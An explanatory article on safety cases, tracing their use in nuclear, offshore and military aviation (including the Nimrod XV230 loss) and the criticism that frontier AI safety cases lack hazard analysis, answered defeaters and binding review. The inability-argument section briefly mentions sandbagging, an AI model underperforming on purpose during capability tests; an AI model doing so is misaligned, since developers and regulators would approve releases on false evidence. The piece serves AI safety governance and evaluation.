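# Safety engineers' criticism that frontier AI safety cases are informal and untested

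## What a safety case is and how AI developers came to write them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Some engineers call it an assurance case. British law has required safety cases from the nuclear industry since 1965 and from oil platforms since the early 1990s. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have drafted them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Several engineers from the older industries have read these drafts and object that AI developers have adopted the name and the diagrams but little of the underlying engineering, and that nobody with the power to reject a case has yet tested one.

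### The parts of a safety case

Most writers start from the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into four parts. The objective, or top-level claim, is the statement about safety that the case must establish. The evidence consists of test results, inspections, calculations and records. The argument explains why that evidence is enough, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer presumes the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

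Take a dough mixer in a bakery (the machine and its figures are invented). A steel hook turns in a bowl under a hinged lid, and a switch cuts the motor when someone lifts the lid. The hook is a hazard, a potential source of harm. A hand in the bowl while the hook turns is a hazardous event, and the risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want AI developers to use the same three definitions. A short safety case for the mixer might run like this:

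- Top-level claim: the mixer is safe enough for trained adults to use in this bakery, with a service every six months.
  - Argument: the mixer has two hazards, the hook and the mains supply, and it is safe enough if both are under control. This step rests on a side-claim that there is no third hazard.
    - Claim 1: the hook will not injure a hand.
      - Argument: a hand can reach the hook only through the open lid, and the hook stops before the hand gets there.
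        - Claim 1.1: lifting the lid cuts the motor. Evidence: 1,000 openings on a new machine without a failure.
        - Claim 1.2: the hook stops faster than a hand can reach it. Evidence: the hook stops in 0.3 seconds with a full bowl, and the quickest of twenty volunteers needed 0.8 seconds.
    - Claim 2: the mains supply will not give anyone a shock. Argument: the wiring meets the electrical code, which covers machines of this kind. Evidence: an electrician's inspection report.

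The layout follows Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), one of the two usual ways to diagram a safety argument. The other, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and adds boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. The two notations differ partly in their shapes and arrows. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, adds that CAE places more emphasis on the written justification of each step, and GSN on the structure of the whole argument.

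The mixer's case has holes. Stiff dough slows the hook, so timing it with a full bowl doesn't show how long it coasts in an empty one. Opening a new machine a thousand times doesn't show how the switch will work once flour gets into it. A baker in a hurry may tape the switch down. Each of these is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, likens defeaters to hazards, because a defeater is a way for the argument to go wrong, much as a hazard is a way for the system to go wrong, and a reviewer can look for them step by step. The remedy may be more evidence (such as timing the hook with the bowl empty), a change to the machine, or a narrower claim.

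Even if the engineers deal with every defeater they can think of, the switch may still fail between two services. The risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk, and a named person or body has to accept it, in this case presumably the owner of the bakery. No safety case brings the risk to zero or amounts to a proof. Rushby describes the arguments as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and notes that logicians have no agreed method for measuring how strong such support is. Much of the dispute about AI safety cases stems from the lack of such a method.

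### Prescribed rules and explicit arguments

Older safety law mostly prescribed what people had to build. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. British law then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such a rule helps prevent a repeat of the accident that prompted it, but not kinds of accident that haven't happened yet. Modern guidelines are less crude but still somewhat prescriptive. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs and, as Rushby notes, gives no explicit rationale for them. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets the goal, and the developer chooses the methods and evidence and must explain why they suffice.

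British nuclear engineers were writing such explanations for their designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives. Engineers began to make the argument explicit in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system and they found no good way to fit computers into a narrative. Readers still often had to dig the argument out of long stretches of prose, and the diagrams came from efforts in the 1990s to spare them that work.

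Accidents spread the idea to other industries. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018) recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of the change, which is encouraging but doesn't show that safety cases caused the fall. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, traces the duty to produce safety cases for railways to the standard EN 50129.

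Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and found that national regulators can typically withhold or withdraw permission to operate a system. External review is any examination of a safety case by people outside the organisation that wrote it. The review is binding if the reviewing body can also refuse or stop the system's operation.

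### The move to AI

In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for advanced AI. Other researchers had called on developers to show that their systems were safe, and a bill proposed in California asked for a "positive safety determination", but neither specified what the evidence should look like. A safety case seemed a way to do so. Clymer and colleagues define it more narrowly than most writers do. A developer has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe (thousands of deaths, say, or billions of dollars in damage) stays below a threshold such as 0.1 per cent for as long as a deployment lasts. To justify adopting the method, they cited the six British industries reviewed by Sujan and colleagues. That review, written to advise hospitals, also reported criticism of "tick-box" practice and a lack of evidence that safety cases work.

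Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four types and illustrated them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security firm vouches for its safety (deference). They expected developers to move through the types in that order as models grew more capable. They also recommended that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, written by a red team of outsiders who look for ways the system could do harm. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had already examined and rejected risk cases, and that the people who proposed them meant them to replace safety cases.

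In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI described how a company might use a safety case. A developer writes it, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. Their illustrative example covers a model available to anyone with a free account. In it, the developer commits to showing that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software that users build around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that a case structured this way would be sound.

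Buhl and colleagues also compare the safety case with the safety framework, a company-wide plan that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for, the thresholds that trigger further precautions, and the precautions themselves. Four companies had published a framework by then, and sixteen had promised to. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers only one. The safety case can document that the developer followed its framework for that model, but Buhl and colleagues say the developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model under the thresholds is safe enough to release.

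The third push came from the UK government, whose AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) announced a research programme on safety cases in 2024, with two frontier developers and several research groups as partners. AISI pointed out that Anthropic's plans for more capable models then included "affirmative cases" and that Google DeepMind had made a safety case, validated by a red team, one of its levels of mitigation. The programme works with sketches, which are partial or hypothetical safety cases written to explore what a full one would need, and templates, which are rough arguments that a developer can fill in for a particular system. It uses these because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede on the institute's behalf in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

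### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. It was a natural starting point for safety cases because developers already relied on it, often without saying so, whenever they tested a model for a dangerous skill and released it after a poor score. Clymer and colleagues set out what such a release assumes. First, a red team has listed the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe, and has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that any system able to carry out those plans should be able to do. Second, the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on worked examples. Third, fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. Fourth, the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use. Fifth, the red team is about as inventive as the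 people and systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues think this last assumption may be difficult to justify.

The fullest early example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a template for cyberattack risks written jointly by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the government institute. The researchers meant it as a proof of concept that would make the hidden argument explicit. Its top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They deliberately kept this claim qualitative because they thought a number would suggest a rigour that the field could not deliver. That seems at odds with the one-in-ten-million figure that two of them had used as an illustration a month earlier.

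From there the tree divides into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks divide into risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and the developer must show that the AI model cannot raise this person's ability to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues advise testing the easiest risk models first, reasoning that an AI model too weak for the simplest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. The bottom of the tree contains the scores, together with claims that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers got the AI model to show its full ability. Testers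 might fail to do so because they don't try hard enough, or because the AI model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

For the branch on novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Feakins and colleagues object that the diagram links this claim directly to its evidence with no argument between them. The accompanying text supplies some reasoning, so the fault is partly in the notation. But monitoring and emergency plans concern what the developer will do when something goes wrong. They are not evidence of what the model cannot do, so this branch is no longer an inability argument.

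Goemans and colleagues name defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) throughout the tree, including the commercial incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly, but leave most of them for whoever writes a real case to answer. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong for weak models but expected them to fail for any system able to automate half of all cognitive work, because such a system would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

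### Two kinds of critic

Some safety engineers distrust safety cases in any industry. The best known is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. Her central worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes. She thinks a safety case can do harm beyond the expense of producing it. If she is right, asking AI developers for better safety cases would be a mistake.

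Others favour the method but say that AI developers do not yet practise it properly. They include Ibrahim Habli of the University of York and Robin Bloomfield, who helped to develop structured safety cases following the nuclear industry and whom Goemans and colleagues thank for comments on their template. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern but reject some other objections, which they say rest on false premises. Clymer and Buhl both recommend safety cases because other industries have used them. Habli, with Feakins and Morgan, argues that the record of nuclear power or the railways gives no reason to trust AI safety cases if developers carry over none of the techniques that those industries used.

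The two camps want different remedies, but their criticisms of the AI safety cases written so far amount to three complaints. First, the cases lack rigour, because developers argue for safety without doing the hazard analysis and design work that should support the argument. Second, the cases list defeaters (reasons the argument could fail) only as illustrations and leave them unanswered. Third, no frontier AI safety case has faced binding review.

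## Confirmation bias in safety cases and the answers to Leveson

Nancy Leveson distrusts safety cases because she thinks people tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to show. She argued in 2011 that an engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for tests that the system passes and count ambiguous results in its favour. Even an honest engineer can do this, and the same engineer would choose different tests and read the results differently if asked to show that the system is unsafe.

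The gaps in the dough mixer's safety case are of this kind. The test results were true, and each supported a claim the engineers had to make. A colleague assigned to prove the mixer dangerous would have started with the empty bowl and the floury switch.

Leveson expects the argument to lead its reviewer in the same way. The reviewer receives the claims in the author's order, each with its evidence, and can check every step without thinking of a danger that the diagram omits. The mixer's safety case includes a side-claim that there is no third hazard, but the reviewer has to examine the machine itself to test that claim.

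In July 2020, Leveson added an objection about timing in her *White Paper on Limitations of Safety Assurance and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. She wrote that after people have finished designing a system, they put a lot of effort into working out how to assure that it is safe. An argument written then does not make the system any safer. If engineers discover a hazard that late, a redesign may cost too much, and they have to rely on operating procedures, which Leveson thinks do only limited good.

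Leveson's remedy is for safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Designers already try to build a safe system and to satisfy themselves that they have done so, and a second team with the same aim will mostly repeat their work. If the safety engineers find a specific hazard, the designers can remove or control it, whereas evidence that a system "is safe" is much harder to find.

### The Nimrod safety case

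Much of Leveson's evidence concerns one aircraft, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230. This reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The fire started in a bay that had no fire suppression and that the crew could not reach. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

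Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The manufacturers had created the danger by fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding another hot component in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A safety case should have caught the combination, and regulations of 2002 required one for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

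BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was among them. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off the work, without reading any of BAE's reports.

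In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers that the Nimrod's safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the aircrew or engineers at the aircraft's base had helped to write it, and very few of them knew it existed. He called the result "paper safety", by which he meant a large volume of documents declaring the aircraft safe while its actual dangers went unexamined.

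Some of this fits Leveson's account closely. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. The people working on the safety case had to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, and did so largely by collecting old design documents. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a specialist who worked on the British safety regulator's response to the review, describes this as an "archaeological" exercise that replaced fresh analysis. Haddon-Cave also lists "self-fulfilling prophesies" among a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally, because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe.

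Other parts of the story fit confirmation bias less well. The reports listed the hazard that killed the crew and marked it as unfinished, so anyone who opened them could have seen it. The bias Leveson describes would more likely lead an author to omit such a hazard or explain it away. BAE's concealment and two sets of reviewers who did not read the reports seem to account for much of the failure, and the ministry was also going through years of budget cuts. Confirmation bias is most plausible at the last step, when the ministry's team judged the risk of a catastrophic fire tolerable in an aircraft that everyone believed to be safe.

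Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod, and he did not conclude that safety cases were a bad idea. In 2017 he called them "invaluable tools", though he also said that in some fields they had "become part of the problem". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* repeats only the criticism, using the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

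*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that the problems Leveson identifies echo those Haddon-Cave found. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because she wrote two years after his review and drew on it heavily. Evidence that Lord Cullen heard after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999 offers better support, because it came from another industry several years before the Nimrod's loss. He heard that railway operators relied on outside consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened on the ground. One witness said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. However, these complaints concern bureaucracy and poor auditing more than biased reasoning.

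Haddon-Cave's remedy is similar to Leveson's but not the same. He recommended that the ministry keep the concept but rename the documents "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. But he defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable), so its author would still know the conclusion in advance. His more practical recommendations were to stop having industry write the documents and to give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them.

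The review's lessons have outlasted the new name. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, the review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. The authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for people who write military air safety cases, still uses the old term and devotes a chapter to pitfalls, with the Nimrod as its main example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a similar list of pitfalls. Reading about the bias may not make authors less prone to it.

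### Wilkinson's defence of the offshore regime

The first detailed reply to Leveson came within weeks, in Peter Wilkinson's (2011) review of her paper. Wilkinson had a stake in the argument because he had helped develop the British offshore regime in the 1990s and had then been the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator. He objected most to Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". She cited no source for it, and Wilkinson said the published North Sea figures did not support it.

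Wilkinson is right that Leveson gave no support for the claim, but his figures cannot show the opposite either. The series he points to starts in the late 1990s, and Britain introduced the offshore regime in the early 1990s, so the series has no data from before the regime to compare against. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, goes further than Wilkinson and asserts, without support, that major accidents, which used to recur in the North Sea, have ceased since the regime began.

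Even if true, a statement of that kind would be only limited evidence that safety cases work. Suppose that 200 platforms each have a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident in any year (the figures are invented). On average there would be one accident every five years, and the chance of a decade without one would be about 14 per cent. If safety cases halved the risk, the chance of such a decade would rise to about 37 per cent. A decade without a major accident would therefore be some evidence that the risk had fallen, but it could easily be luck, and it would not show whether safety cases or other changes after Piper Alpha were responsible.

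The more plentiful figures on minor accidents do not solve the problem either. Wilkinson warns that counts of ordinary workplace injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because the two do not rise and fall together. Rushby cites a 75 per cent fall in reportable offshore accidents in favour of safety cases, but Wilkinson's warning weakens that evidence, at least if most of those accidents were ordinary injuries.

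Wilkinson grants that Leveson makes "some important points" about confirmation bias. He answers that the British and Australian regimes emphasize rigorous challenge by a regulator for this very reason, and complains that her paper neglects the regulator's role. This is a good answer where the challenge really happens. In the Nimrod's case, the ministry could have refused the work, and it had hired an independent adviser to examine it, but neither the ministry nor the adviser read the reports properly. The authority to reject a safety case is useful only if the reviewers also have the time, skill and inclination to find fault with it, and Leveson doubts that regulators generally have the expertise.

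Wilkinson also points out that rules share the weakness Leveson finds in safety cases. A regulator who prescribes rules in effect promises that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is just as hard to prove. Leveson had compared safety cases unfavourably with the way the United States Navy certifies its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that one organisation running a few classes of similar boats can write detailed rules for them, whereas offshore companies operate many kinds of platform, often with a unique design. If he is right, the choice between rules and arguments depends partly on how varied and how new the systems are. But he does not show that people who write safety arguments are less biased than inspectors with a checklist.

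### Is "confirmation bias" the right name?

In 2014, members of a mailing list for system-safety engineers argued over that comparison. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor restated Leveson's claim as one about regimes. In his version, people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe when they work from a safety case than when they tick off specific precautions during development. He was willing to consider that this might be true of the American oil industry, but he did not accept that "confirmation bias" explained it.

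He based this on companies he knew that presented the same case for the same equipment both in civil aviation, which certifies against prescribed objectives, and under safety case regimes. The assessors he respected worked the same way in both settings, and he saw no sign of systematic bias in either. He did think regulations could bias people, and gave the example of a clause in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, that lets a company reuse old software as "proven in use" if it meets requirements he considered weak.

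If companies do submit the same material under both regimes, switching from one to the other may change less than Leveson supposes. But he was describing assessors he knew and admired, and her argument begins with authors. An author could be biased under both regimes, and identical documents would not reveal it. His observation bears on whether safety cases are worse than the alternative, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer who sets out to find hazards discovers more of them than one who sets out to argue for safety.

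The same contributor also wrote that people who criticise safety arguments are "almost inevitably right", and yet some of the systems turn out to be acceptably safe. This complicates Leveson's remedy, because if a determined critic can find flaws in nearly every argument, finding them does not distinguish dangerous systems from acceptably safe ones. Leveson's reversal should produce a better list of hazards, but somebody must still decide when the remaining hazards are small enough and justify that decision with an argument.

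### What the defenders at York concede

The most telling concession comes from the University of York, where Kelly and others developed much of the theory of safety cases. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins still reject some objections, such as the claim that engineers only produce a safety case at the end of development. The early researchers at York and at Adelard, the consultancy where Bloomfield worked, wanted engineers to develop the case alongside the system and maintain it for as long as the system was in use.

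That answers the claim about "only ever", but instructions are a poor guide to practice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins themselves describe significant uncertainty about the gap between the methods researchers publish and what companies do. Kelly, whose article on the subject Haddon-Cave recommends, warned in 2008 of the "Apologetic Safety Case", in which an author explains away a defect because a redesign would cost too much. He also warned that colourful diagrams can give author and reader false confidence. Leveson is therefore wrong that the method itself leaves assurance until late, but at least sometimes right that people use it that way.

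The York researchers accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. Hobbs goes further, writing that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. If so, telling authors to be careful will not be enough, and someone else has to question the case. Kelly noted that this takes a separate skill, which organisations too often lack.

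### The evidence that safety cases work

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. A safety case regime costs money that a company could spend on other precautions, so they think researchers should ask whether, where and how it does better than the alternatives. There is hardly any research on that question.

One of the earlier studies, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra Group, covered the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British regime. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some firms doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review collected opinions and did not measure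 whether accidents became rarer.

In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill published a study for NASA of what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". From a literature review and interviews with practitioners they drew seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they allocate responsibility better. As Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out, the interviews are self-reports, and the literature contains very little systematic empirical work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and experts about their perceptions. People who have spent years writing safety cases may well know what the method does for them, but they are probably also more inclined than others to believe evidence in its favour.

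The York researchers call reports on large projects, such as an account of the body that oversaw safety in the Channel Tunnel, "little more than detailed anecdotes". None of these works compares similar systems built with and without a safety case. Nor has anyone shown that safety cases do harm, and prescriptive standards have rarely been tested any better.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins sketch a study that might do better. For a piece of aircraft software, engineers would produce a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, or the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether this work improved the engineers' understanding of the hazards, and would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel brakes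 but reduce accidents for a system that taxis an unmanned aircraft, because the taxiing system is less familiar. They admit that the study would be expensive and that managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice.

They also want researchers to test theories of how a safety case changes what engineers do, including unflattering ones. They suggest research might find that a safety case helps only when its writers expect a regulator to review it rigorously. That would reconcile much of the disagreement between Leveson and Wilkinson, but nobody has established it yet.

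### A developer's case for its own model

Leveson's 2011 paper, the Nimrod review and Wilkinson's reply are about aircraft, submarines and oil platforms, and none discusses frontier AI. The mailing-list dispute is also about industrial systems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins come closest to it with their imagined taxiing system. Whether the objection applies to a language model can only be inferred, though there are reasons to think it applies more strongly.

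One source of bias is commercial pressure. A frontier developer builds the model, chooses and runs the tests, writes the argument and earns money from the release. Goemans and colleagues list this incentive among their defeaters. Haddon-Cave advised keeping safety cases "home-grown", by which he meant that the armed forces and their regulator should write them, not the manufacturer. An AI developer is both manufacturer and operator, so his advice doesn't settle whether it should write its own. It knows its system better than any consultant would, but like BAE it has an interest in declaring the job finished.

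The inability argument has a problem that the mixer does not, because careless testing tends to support it. A careless test of the lid switch tends to produce failures, which count against the claim that the switch works. But a developer who wants to show that a model cannot help with a cyberattack needs the model to fail, and weak prompts, poor tools or too little time will all produce the low score that supports release. A tester who is slightly too ready to stop can therefore get the wrong answer without any dishonest intent.

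Much AI testing already aims to find ways a system might be unsafe, as Leveson recommends. Red teams try to make models do harm, and good capability tests are designed to bring out dangerous skills. Confirmation bias can still affect which attacks people attempt, how long they continue, and which results they include in the argument. The risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommended is one answer to this, and counter-cases are another. In 2026, outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case adopted Leveson's stance and looked for ways the model might be unsafe.

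In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that frontier AI companies should publish how much risk they think their systems currently pose, with the evidence for and against, instead of an argument that the systems are safe. One of his reasons is the effect on what people inside and outside a company believe. He argues that a company that has to argue for safety gets into the habit of reasoning towards that conclusion. This is close to Leveson's point, applied to a whole organisation and its public.

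Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who also write about frontier AI, want developers to keep the safety case and do the engineering that should support it. They answer proposals to replace safety cases with risk cases by citing the Ministry of Defence's rejection of risk cases. That rejection shows that an experienced organisation saw no advantage in the change, but it is not evidence about how safety case authors reason, so it does not answer the concern about confirmation bias. Their wider complaint about missing hazard analysis seems a better answer, because a company that has not looked for its hazards will also leave them out of a risk report.

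A risk report does make it easier for a developer to be candid, because admitting to a serious chance of catastrophe would make a safety case fail but not a risk report. Where no one can block a release, this favours Greenblatt's proposal, since readers at least learn what the company believes. A safety case would be more useful to a regulator with the power to refuse, because it obliges the developer to show that the risk is acceptable and gives the regulator grounds to say no. In either case, the company writes the document and will be under pressure to make the risk look small.

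The claim that arguing for a system's safety makes people overlook its dangers would be easier to test on AI models than on aircraft. Researchers could give two teams the same model and the same budget, tell one to argue that the model is safe and the other that it is unsafe, and compare the dangers each team finds. This would take weeks, while the study of aircraft software would take five years of flying.

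## Arguments written after the model is built

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep writing safety cases but start them much earlier. They think a safety case should run from a system's first design to its retirement and record the decisions that made the system safe. They object that developers of frontier AI have so far started their safety cases when the model is finished and argued that nobody found anything dangerous in it. The three researchers, all at the University of York, posted their paper in March 2026, and a shorter version came out that July in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

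### From design to retirement

For the dough mixer, a case of this kind would begin during design. The engineers would record why the hook has to turn as fast as it does, and why they chose a switch on the lid over a lock that holds the lid shut until the hook stops. Later entries would cover how the bakery maintains the switch, what the engineers changed after the first complaints, and how the owner should dispose of the machine. The case would still include the 1,000 openings of the lid, as a check on a design whose reasons the reviewer already knows.

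Feakins and colleagues make the same point with aircraft. Manufacturers do test how a propeller survives hitting a bird, but this is one step among many. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Test flights without a crash would not be enough on their own, because they cover only the conditions the testers tried. An engineer who knows how a part works can often predict what it will do in other conditions.

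For a language model, the record might start with management deciding whether to build a system that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read. It would include any filtering of the training data to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and later training meant to stop the model from sharing what it had still learned about them. It would then cover the tests before release, the monitoring after it and, eventually, the model's retirement. The York team think AI developers are well placed to keep such a record because they already publish evaluations and system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and the precautions against them.

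The main weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that nobody can calculate from a list of training decisions what a language model will do, whereas an engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break. Feakins and colleagues accept that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, will probably struggle with networks of this size. A developer who has filtered its training data still has to test the finished model to find out whether the filtering worked, so the record of decisions cannot replace tests to the extent that it does in aviation. But a reviewer can use the record to decide what to test. If the filter handled only English text, for example, the reviewer would test the model in other languages.

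The force of this demand also depends on the type of argument. An inability argument involves few design decisions to record, because usually nobody decided that the model should be bad at, say, breaking into computers. The demand has more force once a model has the dangerous skill and the developer relies on training and safeguards to keep people from using it, because somebody has chosen those precautions over others and can explain why.

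### How far the main charge holds

The works that Feakins and colleagues criticise do concentrate on deployment. Clymer and colleagues argue about a "deployment window" and say they focus on deployment decisions, though they note that developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training. Goemans and colleagues also wrote their cyber template for deployment decisions. They call assurance at earlier stages important and expect future safety cases to inform decisions to start or continue a training run, but they think nobody can yet write a case that covers every risk across a system's life.

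Buhl and colleagues come closer to what the critics want. They note that in some settings the developer writes a safety case before building the system and updates it throughout the system's life. Their main example is deployment, but they say a safety case could also inform the decision to begin training. Their illustrative case describes how the developer trained the model.

The charge is therefore a fair description of what these works contain, though Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several of them allude to the other stages. It is less fair if it implies that the writers think safety begins at release. AISI, the British government's institute, defined a safety case in 2024 as an argument that a system is safe in a particular "training or deployment context".

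The York team and Buhl et al. disagree about where a safety case should begin. Buhl et al. insist that it must be about outcomes, and that showing the developer followed a good process or met a design standard is not enough. A developer can make careful decisions at every stage and still produce a dangerous model. The York team worries that a developer with good test results but no account of how it achieved them may just have been lucky or have tested the wrong things. The two positions are compatible, since Buhl et al. also want the case to document how the developer achieved safety.

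The critics press this point partly because other industries' record supports AI safety cases only if developers carry over some of those industries' techniques. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much developers need to carry over. They are carrying over something, because Feakins and colleagues also say that every work they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form.

The York team think the misunderstanding has already spread. They cite a 2025 paper in which Dillon Bowen and colleagues write that, under British defence standards, evaluations need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. Safety engineers consider it basic that testing should continue, and Kelly complained in 2008 of safety cases that end up as "shelf-ware". However, Bowen and colleagues cite both the Ministry of Defence and the AI literature, and the York team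 admit that the mistake could have come from either.

### A claim with no argument beneath it

The easiest specific criticism to check concerns the cyber template's branch on novel attacks. No argument there links the claim to its evidence, which consists of monitoring and two written protocols. Goemans and colleagues describe the notation as including arguments that show how evidence supports claims, so this branch does not follow their own description.

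The missing step would have to be roughly that monitoring would reveal a novel attack within a certain number of days, that the developer would withdraw the model within a few more, and that the harm done in the meantime would be tolerable. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A written protocol shows that the developer has a plan, but not how quickly the plan works. The developer also cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download. Goemans and colleagues do warn that harm may happen faster than monitoring can detect it and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. If they had stated this argument, readers could have seen which part of it each warning undermines.

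The criticism holds for this claim because "no unacceptable risk" from attacks nobody has imagined is extremely broad. Engineers often support a narrow enough claim directly with evidence, as the mixer's engineers did with the lid switch, so the criticism would not hold as a general rule.

### Hard standards, risk cases and security

According to Feakins and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues suggested "concretising" safety arguments into hard standards. The York team object that standards are rigid, whereas regulators adopted safety cases to let developers choose and explain their own methods. For example, a developer could keep passing a fixed list of hacking tasks long after attackers had moved to other techniques.

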